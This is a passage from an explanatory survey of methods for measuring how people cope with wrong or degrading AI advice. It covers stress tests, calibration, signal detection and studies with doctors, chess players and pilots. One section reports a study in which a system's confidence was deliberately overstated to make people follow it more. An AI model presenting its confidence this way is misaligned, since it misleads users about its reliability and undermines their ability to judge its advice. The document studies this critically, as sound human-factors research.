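A common measure is what Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, tries to provide. The Resilience Stress Test has one version for occasional wrong advice and another for an AI that gets worse over time. The first uses the three-step design but looks only at wrong-advice cases:

- Initial accuracy = judgements that were right before the advice ÷ all wrong-advice cases
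- Final accuracy = judgements that were right after the advice ÷ all wrong-advice cases
- Difference = final accuracy − initial accuracy

The doctor in the earlier fracture example had 30 cases with wrong advice, and was right in 20 of them before the advice and 9 after it. Initial accuracy was 0.67 (20/30) and final accuracy was 0.30 (9/30), a difference of −0.37. Relative self-reliance was 0.45 (9/20), because that ratio leaves out the 10 cases the doctor had already misread. If wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, final accuracy equals initial accuracy multiplied by relative self-reliance, here 0.67 × 0.45 = 0.30. Final accuracy therefore depends on both what people knew beforehand and how they treated the advice.

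Liu applied the stress test to data from five published experiments with 1,074 participants in total. Three of them gave these averages for wrong-advice cases:

| Task | Participants | Wrong advice | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching art to its period | 244 members of the public | 5 of 24 cases | 0.512 | 0.340 | −0.172 |
| Judging skin lesions | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 cases | 0.510 | 0.439 | −0.071 |
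| Planning a trip | 258 online participants | 1 of 3 cases | 0.473 | 0.457 | −0.016 |

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions were benign or malignant and told them that the AI was right 80% of the time. In the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, 569 of the dermatologists' 1,115 judgements were right before they saw the advice. After seeing it, they changed 82 right answers to wrong ones and 3 wrong answers to right ones, which left 490 right.

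The cases with wrong advice were also harder than the rest, although the researchers had picked them at random. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right in 51% of these cases and 67% of the others. After seeing it, they were right in 44% and 70%. An evaluator who looked only at final accuracy would have blamed the AI for the whole 26-point gap, although 16 points of it existed before the advice.

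The scoring may exaggerate the loss a little. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and any answer from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 on a malignant lesion would be scored as going from right to wrong, although in a clinic that doubt might lead to a biopsy.

Initial accuracy made an even bigger difference in the trip-planning data from *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024). Participants were asked to choose the route that would take the least time and money, in tasks with 4, 8 or 12 features. Some planned an immediate trip using exact information, while others planned a trip two weeks later using estimates. The researchers concluded that people relied on the AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain.

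Final accuracy on the wrong-advice cases ranged from 0.209 to 0.721 across the six conditions. Liu found that initial accuracy followed almost the same pattern, with many people in the harder conditions wrong from the start. After adjustment for initial accuracy, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.119), so the range in final accuracy alone does not show that complexity makes people much more vulnerable to bad advice.

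This does not prove that complexity is harmless, because each participant had only one wrong-advice case and accuracy that starts low cannot fall far. A fall from 0.20 to 0.10 is smaller than a fall from 0.70 to 0.50, but the first removes half of the right answers and the second less than a third. Evaluations therefore need to report the difference alongside initial accuracy.

### Better calibration without better decisions

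*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who know their own limits cope better with wrong advice. In its logic experiment, 249 people answered two sets of six difficult reasoning questions, with wrong AI advice on two questions in each set. Between the sets, some participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

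Among participants who had misjudged their score on the first set, the tutorial group's average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Some of that improvement may have happened anyway, because people selected for a bad first estimate tend to make a better second one.

Their better calibration did not help them when the advice was wrong. Liu estimated that the tutorial changed final accuracy on those cases by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so a benefit of more than about 6 points is unlikely. Highlighting the passages that had most influenced the AI made no difference either.

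A likely reason is that the tutorial taught people how many questions they got wrong, but not which ones. Someone who learns to expect four right answers instead of five still has to work out, on each question, whether the AI's answer or their own is wrong.

The average may also combine opposite effects on different groups. In a study by He and colleagues, reliance became more appropriate among people who had overestimated themselves, but both reliance and performance got worse among those who had underestimated themselves. The researchers suggest that the underestimators discovered how well they were doing and began to feel superior to the AI. Looking just at cases where the advice was wrong, Liu found only weak evidence that such groups responded differently.

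### When the AI gets worse partway through

An AI can also go from reliable to unreliable while people are using it. For this, Liu compares accuracy after the change with a baseline from before it:

**loss in a period = 1 − (accuracy in that period ÷ baseline accuracy)**

**functional resilience = 1 − average loss over the periods**

If accuracy in a period is above the baseline, the loss counts as zero. The score ranges from 0, if people lost all their accuracy, to 1, if they lost none.

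*Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 100 people worked on 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose a move before they saw the AI's suggestion. In one group, the AI's suggestions were good 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last 10. The other group had the bad AI first.

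| Puzzles | Final accuracy of the group whose AI got worse | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 (baseline) | 0.696 | |
| 21–25 | 0.208 | 1 − 0.208/0.696 = 0.701 |
| 26–30 | 0.328 | 1 − 0.328/0.696 = 0.529 |

The average loss is 0.615, so functional resilience is 0.385. The moves that participants chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable change, so it is unlikely that the later puzzles were harder or that people were getting tired. Participants adapted somewhat in the last five puzzles, but of the 48 whose baseline was high enough to give a stable score, only 4 (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of that baseline.

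Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that, in a chess experiment, poor AI performance lowered people's confidence in themselves, and that this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. If people respond to an AI's mistakes by doubting their own ability, they may keep accepting its advice for longer than they should.

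The score depends heavily on the baseline, rising to 0.443 when the baseline is all of the first 20 puzzles. But both baselines measure how well people did with a good AI, so the loss reflects both that people no longer had useful help and that they followed bad suggestions. Suppose a participant could solve 30% of the puzzles alone, reached 0.696 with the good AI, and ignored the AI once it got worse. That person would score 0.30/0.696, or 0.43, without accepting any bad suggestions.

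In Liu's protocol, the baseline can be either stable performance before the AI changed or performance without AI. The first shows how much performance a hospital would lose if a tool it depends on failed, while the second shows whether staff do worse with the failing tool than with no tool. If the chess group's unaided accuracy had been 0.30, the losses against that baseline would have been 0.307 and 0, for a score of 0.85. An evaluator should report scores against both baselines. Liu also asks for the task, the change in the AI and the length of the observation period, because scores from different tests can't be compared without them.

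Averaging over time can hide how large a loss was at its worst. Suppose people who use one display lose 25% of their accuracy in both periods after an AI gets worse, while people who use another lose 50% in the first period and nothing in the second. Both displays score 0.75. The second is better if early mistakes are easy to correct, but it could be much worse if a nurse has already sent a patient home. Liu therefore also reports the deepest loss, which was 0.701 in the chess experiment.

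### People who ignore all the advice

People who ignore all the advice score well on the difference, as they do on relative self-reliance. Suppose a nurse working alone is right in 60% of cases and ignores an AI that is right in 80%. An equally able colleague uses the advice, and is right in 80% of cases when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. The first nurse looks perfectly resilient but is right in 60% of all cases, while the colleague is right in 72%.

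Similarly, in the art experiment, participants who did better on the wrong-advice cases tended to do worse on the 19 cases with correct advice (a correlation of −0.42). Using the difference instead of final accuracy gave a correlation of −0.61. Many participants who seemed resilient were probably just less willing to change their minds.

The dermatologists were more cautious. They kept 85.6% of their right answers after wrong advice, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases. Their overall accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point, to 65%. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right in 19 of the 24 cases, or 79%. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, which protected them from its mistakes but also meant they benefited less from its correct advice.

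Liu accepts the problem and requires evaluators to report both how much correct advice improves people's performance and how well they maintain their performance when the advice is wrong. If evaluators reported only the second, a designer could raise the resilience score by making the advice harder to find or by adding so many warnings that nobody used it.

### How realistic are staged failures?

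The advice in these experiments was wrong much more often than many practitioners would tolerate. The AI was wrong in about a fifth of the art and skin lesion cases, a third of the trip-planning and logic cases, and most of the later chess puzzles. People who see frequent mistakes may check the advice more carefully, so the tests could underestimate the harm from the rare mistakes of an AI that is almost always right. The chess players also received feedback, whereas a nurse may never learn that a prediction was wrong.

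Many of the mistakes were artificial, too. Küper and colleagues chose the dermatology errors without regard to difficulty, but a real system is more likely to fail on particular kinds of case, such as lesions that look like something else. If dermatologists also find those lesions difficult, they will start with fewer correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change, but they will also be less able to spot the AI's mistake. The sudden change in the chess experiment is also unusual. A hospital's AI might get worse over months as the hospital's patients or equipment change, which users could find harder to notice.

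More realistic tests are difficult because real failures are rare. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a participant would need to see about 250 cases to see five wrong ones. One compromise is to give many participants a long run of good advice followed by one or two mistakes taken from the AI's records. That would be too few mistakes to score each participant reliably, but the group's results would show how people respond to the first failure, before they have reason to expect another.

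The stress test still needs a new experiment. Liu examined the five datasets while developing the measures, so the measures' agreement with the data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The original researchers collected the data for other purposes, and only the chess experiment changed the AI's reliability over time. With five wrong-advice cases per person, each person's accuracy on those cases can change only in steps of 0.2. The advice in all five datasets was simple, such as a label, a move or a route, so the results may not apply to current chatbots, which can produce long arguments for a wrong answer.

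Both methods also measure only a narrow part of resilience as the term is used in resilience engineering, where people adapt by finding new resources or changing their priorities. Participants could keep or change an answer, and the nurses could only give a rating. A fuller test would let them order another measurement, call a colleague or delay the decision, and would record catching a mistake in time separately from not making one.

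## Testing whether advice helps people notice uncertainty

Practitioners have to notice that the advice might be wrong before they order another measurement or call a colleague. An evaluator should test this separately from the final decision, because a nurse may see that a prediction is doubtful without knowing the right answer.

### Low confidence, missing facts and mismatches

Suppose an AI predicts which patients will need emergency care. A nurse could have at least three reasons to doubt a prediction:

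- The model itself reports uncertainty, such as a probability of 55%.
- The case leaves out a relevant fact. A patient's daughter has told the nurse that her father is unusually confused, but nobody has entered this in the record.
- The model has a wrong picture of the patient and cannot detect the mismatch, perhaps because a blood pressure reading in the record belongs to someone else.

Explanations often cover none of these. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) imagine a doctor who receives a predicted diagnosis and a chart of the symptoms that influenced it. The chart does not show that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family, or that the model had little training data on similar patients.

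### What calibration measures

Calibration concerns only the uncertainty that a model reports. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), for which researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

**ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap between average confidence and accuracy)**

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

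A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer has an ECE of 0, but users can't tell from the confidence which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. This model's AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

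Even well-calibrated confidence can mislead when the model lacks a relevant fact. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of needing emergency care for each of 100 patients, and 10 of them do need it. Relatives have said that 20 of the 100 are unusually confused, which the model doesn't know, and 8 of the 10 emergencies are in that group. The risk is then 40% for the confused patients and 2.5% for the others. A nurse who has talked to the relatives should not use the 10% figure for any of these patients, even though it is right on average.

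Calibration doesn't protect against a mismatch either. If the blood pressure reading belongs to someone else, the model's confidence will reflect that person's reading.

### A test of noticing

An evaluator could test whether practitioners notice uncertainty by giving them 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 doubtful, and asking which ones they would check before acting. The doubtful ones should include examples of low confidence, missing facts and mismatches. Experienced staff should classify the recommendations by what a practitioner could have known at the time, because checking a doubtful recommendation is sensible even if it turns out to be right.

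A hit is a doubtful item that the participant marks for checking, and a false alarm is a sound item that they mark. Signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise an alarm, combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0. If people mark sound and doubtful items equally often, d′ is 0.

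Suppose one version of a system puts warnings on selected recommendations and another puts them on everything, with these results:

| | Selective warnings | Warnings on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 80% |
| d′ | 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37 | 1.282 − 0.842 = 0.44 |
| Doubtful items marked | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sound items marked | 16 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
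| Total checks | 30 | 82 |

Putting warnings on everything makes people much worse at telling doubtful items from the rest, as measured by d′. It looks better on hit rate alone because people find 4 more doubtful items, but they check 52 more items to do so.

The evaluator should also calculate d′ separately for low confidence, missing facts and mismatches, using the same false-alarm rate each time, because a confidence display might help people notice only the low-confidence predictions. It also makes sense to ask participants what they would check. A nurse who marks the prediction based on the wrong blood pressure, but plans only to reread the notes, may not find the error.

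One person's d′ is imprecise. With 20 doubtful and 80 sound items, a d′ of 1.37 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 2.0, so comparing two displays takes many participants. If someone marks every doubtful item, *z* is infinite. Evaluators usually avoid this by adding half a mark to each count and one item to each total.

A bigger problem is that asking people what needs checking may make them suspicious. To see whether people notice uncertainty without being asked, the evaluator could give another group the same items as ordinary work, with a button for requesting more information, and record when they use it.

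### What people infer from a model's words

Designers can express uncertainty in numbers, graphics or words. According to *U-Lens* (2026), words are especially prominent in chatbots because people already use language to ask questions and interpret the answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge a model's confidence from its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants could not see this internal confidence.

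The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on the model, while participants' estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, since participants' estimates had a much higher ECE than the models' confidence. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

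In the second experiment, 179 other people saw answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with just the answer and the phrase. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers looked only at responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence.

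Participants' answers did not improve, however. When they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching phrases helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they did not know enough to find better ones. A doctor who can examine the patient or phone a specialist has more ways to find a better answer. An evaluator who scored only the final answers would have missed that participants got better at noticing doubtful ones.

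Models do not reliably choose matching phrases by themselves. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged, or expressed doubt, in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A reader who checked every hedged answer and no others would therefore have a d′ of only about 0.54.

The models were even less likely to point out missing facts. Some questions left out what they referred to. The models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and 52% were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

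Language models may also express uncertainty least often when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious.

### Hedges in the wrong places

More hedging may not help people notice uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI must pick it from 24 that are easy to confuse. The person sees the target pattern but not the pieces. In the main study, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had chosen correctly.

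With the AI's ordinary messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones (AUC 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and, because they knew which moves were wrong, a hedge on those moves. Participants then accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. If each rejection counts as a sign of noticing, the hit rate is 64% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, which gives a d′ of 1.00.

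A real AI doesn't have that knowledge when it hedges. When the researchers placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, people deferred to them without making better decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. A rubric that rewards expressions of doubt therefore needs to account for whether the AI expresses doubt about the answers that warrant it.

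The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to its errors because it reflected only some of their causes. In tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, reported uncertainty rose when the instructions were vague. But it barely changed when other pieces also looked plausible, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. When the models saw the pieces as images, they asked for clarification in only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. Participants judged recordings and could not ask the AI questions, so the study does not show how well a live conversation would have corrected the mistakes.

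### Lists of possible answers

A system can give several possible answers instead of hedging one. A prediction set is a list of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate. The usual method, conformal prediction, adds a step to an existing model to decide which answers to include. In an example from *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), the set {B, D} at 95% confidence means the patient has either disease B or disease D with 95% probability. A user who wants more confidence gets a longer list.

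Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the user. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who recognises the right answer whenever the list contains it, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. Suppose lists of two contain the right answer 90% of the time and lists of five contain it 98% of the time. The longer lists raise the expert's accuracy from 90% to 98% but lower the guesser's from 45% to about 20%. The accuracy of someone who acts as the expert half the time and guesses otherwise would also fall, from 67.5% to about 59%.

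A practitioner could take an unusually long list as a sign that the AI needs more information. In *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do science, a model that used both the current state and the question produced shorter lists than one that used only the question, and the two models' lists contained the right answer about equally often.

But the promised rate holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to set up the method. If the record contains someone else's blood pressure, the list could be short and wrong. Simulated users also cannot show whether a long list leads a nurse to investigate or just to choose the most familiar diagnosis. An evaluator could find out by using such lists in the test of noticing.

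### When overstated confidence helps

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) improved people's decisions by deliberately overstating the advice's confidence, which seems to contradict the case for calibration. Participants matched paintings to periods, identified cities from photographs, looked for sarcasm in online comments and guessed people's incomes from census data. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice.

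The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI. It was right about 80% of the time and well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. From the responses of 246 people, the researchers built a model of how people react to advice, and used it to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the most accurate final answers. For the recommended answer, their formula amounts to:

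**log odds shown = α × original log odds + β**

With α and β both set to 1, for instance, advice with 60% confidence would appear as 80%, and 90% would appear as 96%.

The researchers then compared the adjusted confidence with the original figures, using 50 new participants per task. The adjusted confidence improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities.

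This probably happened because the advice was generally more accurate than the participants, who did not follow it enough. The advice was right 90% of the time in the paintings task and 87% of the time in the cities task. Overstating its confidence led people to follow it more, so the best-calibrated model does not always give the most helpful advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and how often people changed their responses, but did not ask people which recommendations needed checking, so the result is not evidence that they noticed uncertainty more often. The formula keeps the recommendations in the same order of confidence, so the AUC stays the same. But a practitioner who checks everything below 75% would stop checking a recommendation if the formula raised its confidence from 60% to 80%.

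The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or study how people adapt to the advice over time. A practitioner who discovered the exaggeration might reasonably start to discount every figure.

### Showing the data behind the advice

Displaying a model's confidence cannot reveal a mismatch that the model has not detected. Morey and Rayo proposed in 2024 that designers show the underlying data beside the machine's interpretation, so people can see where the two conflict.

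The proposal would suit an imaginary case from AI Frontiers, in which a dashboard labels a patient "low risk" because the software has missed a slow rise in heart rate over several hours. If the dashboard showed those hours of heart rate beside the label, the nurse could see the rise and question the label. The patient's daughter also remarks on his confusion, but the display would not help with that because it is not in the data.

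Showing practitioners the data may not be enough to help them notice uncertainty. In the nursing study described earlier, annotations that highlighted relevant data made no significant difference when nurses also saw the AI's prediction.

A study of a simulated Mars landing produced more encouraging results. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh first described it in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) and published it as *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024). Participants recruited online played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe or abort. The study had two phases, with 90 people in each.

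Some participants first saw the information the AI used: the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe. All participants then studied six charts of the planned landing, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Each person did this for ten landings.

In the first phase, the AI's recommendations were always right. Before seeing them, participants with the background information reached the same decision as the AI 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those with only the charts. The information therefore improved their own judgement.

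In the second phase, the AI was right in 60% of the landings and failed in particular weather conditions. Participants who had the information were significantly less likely to accept its wrong recommendations, though they still accepted roughly 40% of them. According to the abstract in the US Department of Energy's record of the study, participants could tell when to trust the advice. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

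The AI failed in certain weather, and participants could see the weather on the screen, so the information was unusually well suited to exposing the AI's errors. Participants also had to assess the conditions before they saw the recommendation, which may have mattered as much as the data. The study therefore supports giving people data and making them use it, but it does not show that a chart beside a prediction would have the same effect.

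In a follow-up, *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared this approach with explanations. They analysed data from 180 participants working with the AI that was right 60% of the time. Some saw the background information, some a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, some both and some neither. Final decisions were right about 70% of the time with neither and about 80% of the time with either or both.

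The explanation alone made people slightly more likely to change their decision to match the AI's. But the explanations for wrong recommendations also hinted at the error, because they cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendations. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer might not have helped at all. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers took the results for two groups from their earlier experiments: the group given background information and the group given neither background information nor an explanation.

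### The cost of warnings

Warnings about doubtful advice can cause the same fatigue as the false sepsis alerts mentioned earlier. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that nurses often miss alarms from medical devices. A display that helps people notice doubtful advice in a half-hour test could fail on a ward where nurses see hundreds of warnings a week.

As advice improves and fewer recommendations are doubtful, people need more checks to find each doubtful one. In the example above, 20 of the 100 recommendations were doubtful, and selective warnings led to about two checks for each doubtful item found. If only 2 in 100 were doubtful and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, people would make 21 checks and find 1.4 doubtful items on average, or 15 checks for each one found, although d′ would still be 1.37. At two minutes per check, a nurse would spend half an hour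 finding each doubtful item, which is reasonable for a possible missed emergency but not for a spelling mistake in a discharge letter. The evaluator should therefore recalculate the number of checks using the share of doubtful advice expected in practice.

To detect indifference, the evaluator needs to repeat the test after people have used the system for some weeks, and report the hit and false-alarm rates as well as d′. Suppose the hit rate falls from 70% to 40% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. Then d′ hardly changes, from 1.37 to 1.39, because people can still tell doubtful advice from sound advice. But they now check so little that they miss 60% of the doubtful items, twice as many as before.

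## Recommendations, hints and independent judgements compared

Two systems can use the same data and be right equally often, yet lead people to different decisions because they leave different parts of the thinking to the person. The table shows six forms of support for a nurse whose patient's blood pressure is falling.

| Form | What the nurse sees | What the nurse must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Call the emergency team" | Decide whether to accept it |
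| Hint | The falling readings, highlighted | Work out the cause and choose what to do |
| Attention signal | "Check this patient now" | Find the problem and its cause, and choose what to do |
| Evaluative AI | Evidence for and against each explanation the nurse considers | Think of explanations, weigh the evidence and choose |
| Cognitive forcing | A recommendation, but only after recording a decision | Make a full assessment, then decide whether to change it |
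| Independent judgements | No advice, but a colleague decides if the nurse and the AI disagree | Make a full assessment without help |

### A poor route, suggested early

Designers often rely on a person to catch the mistakes of a brittle system. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, found that the form of the advice affects how well people do this. They studied 30 airline pilots and 27 dispatchers, the airline staff who help plan flights from the ground. When the computer suggested a route early on, it influenced how people assessed the situation and compared alternatives, and a poor suggestion could lead them to a poor decision.

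Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, give the pilots' results in detail. Each pilot had to steer four flights around bad weather, using one of three versions of a planning tool:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the second version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
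- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software's first choice was a route between two large thunderstorms. It was a poor choice because the storms could easily grow and merge, but the software treated the forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose this route, compared with three who could ask for suggestions and four who got them automatically.

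Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. With ten pilots per group, a difference between one pilot and four could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.30). The pilots' comments as they worked are better evidence.

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who sketched, so they did not accept the suggestion blindly. But several drew a western route, saw moderate turbulence near the end of it and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was there. They treated the suggestion as the default and examined the alternative more critically.

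In an easier case, pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route, so they saw on a close-up map how near it came to a storm. Six of these ten pilots left more room around the storm than the computer's route did. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 took the computer's route, usually after looking only at a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable, but only the sketchers had clearly thought about what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

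Pilots who sketched their own routes also made poor choices. In another case, four of the ten sketchers flew south of a storm, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. Three sketchers had never looked at the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one sketcher chose a detour that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. The automatic suggestions helped pilots find efficient routes but made them worse at judging a bad one, so an evaluator needs to test both good and bad suggestions.

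### Ranked airports or local hints

In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups of a system for diversions, which are landings at an airport other than the planned one. In the imagined emergency, a passenger had a heart attack.

One mock-up ranked the surrounding airports by criteria that the pilot could set, such as runway length and distance to a hospital. The pilot then had to check the airports at the top of the list. The other mock-up displayed warnings throughout the flight beside particular facts, such as a storm on the way to one airport or an unreliable helicopter service at another, and left the pilot to compare the airports without a ranking.

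The researchers asked what pilots would do if the system lacked important information, such as that a no-fly zone had closed off the best airport. The pilots rejected the idea, assumed in much research on AI advice, that people should calibrate their trust by judging whether each recommendation deserves it. Seven of the eight said they would use the system only if they could rely on it. One said of having to question it each time, "Then it occupies me more than making the decision myself." Yet six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would decide for themselves first.

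Zhang and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction with the idea of appropriation, which means that users make a tool their own by fitting it into their work, sometimes in ways its designers did not expect. The pilots did not want the extra job of marking the system's answers. They wanted to use it within their own decision, for instance to confirm a plan or to find something they had missed. The researchers identify three features that would help:

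- **Transparency.** Pilots wanted to see where a fact came from and how old it was.
- **Directability.** They wanted to steer the system, for example by hiding an airport they had already ruled out.
- **Continuous support.** Using the system in normal flight would let them plan ahead and get to know it before an emergency.

Five pilots preferred the ranking, partly because the screen with the hints was cluttered, and two preferred the hints. But they had only watched demonstrations, and what pilots like may not be what improves their decisions. Pilots who appropriate the tool also still need to spot wrong recommendations. A pilot who hasn't heard about the no-fly zone could use the tool fluently and still head for the closed airport. An evaluator could test appropriation by giving pilots a relevant fact that the system can't take into account, and recording whether they can work it into their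 use of the tool or have to abandon the tool.

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

The following year, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested working versions with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. All the pilots had a table of facts about nearby airports. Eight had only the table. Another eight also got up to three recommended airports once an emergency began, and eight got hints throughout the flight but no recommendations. The last eight got hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. In all three AI versions, yellow and red highlights marked possible problems at each airport.

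The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, from the suggested airport to the facts for and against it, and continuous hints to support forward reasoning, from the facts to an airport. The pilots' behaviour after an engine failure mostly fitted this. All eight pilots given recommendations alone started from the recommended airports, while six of the eight given hints came up with their own options.

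Another scenario tested whether pilots would notice what the system had left out. A power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the system recommended nearby Hanover. It did not consider traffic, although many other flights to Hamburg would also be diverting to Hanover. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, as did four with hints, three with both and one with no AI. The other two pilots in the recommendation group did consider it, and both were among the three who had ignored the recommendations.

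Recommendations were significantly worse than no AI (*p* = 0.02), but the difference between recommendations and hints (six pilots against four) could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that hints are safer. The researchers told any pilot who asked that the airline would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, which may have made Hanover more attractive in every group.

The hints caused a different problem by drawing too much attention to a minor fact. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system highlighted this in red. Pilots who saw the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many who saw the red highlight found it hard to ignore, even though they agreed that the runway was safe. A hint can therefore act as a recommendation against an option, so an evaluator should check whether the strength of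 each warning matches the importance of the fact.

Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. Combining the two helped most in a medical emergency over the sea. Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, though the difference was of borderline significance (*p* = 0.07). Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the aircraft had moved a long way by the time the pilots had dealt with it.

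In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which the version without AI also provided. Only three wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the fuel estimate included the final reserve. Explaining how the model reached its ranking would not have answered these questions about the figures.

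The study also found a risk in letting users steer a system. Some pilots edited the criteria when the system did not recommend the airport they favoured. Those who got their favourite to the top took this as confirmation, although it was there only because they had changed the criteria. One pilot tried this without success and then reconsidered. Evaluators who measure how often a person's choice matches the system's recommendation should therefore record whether the person changed the settings first.

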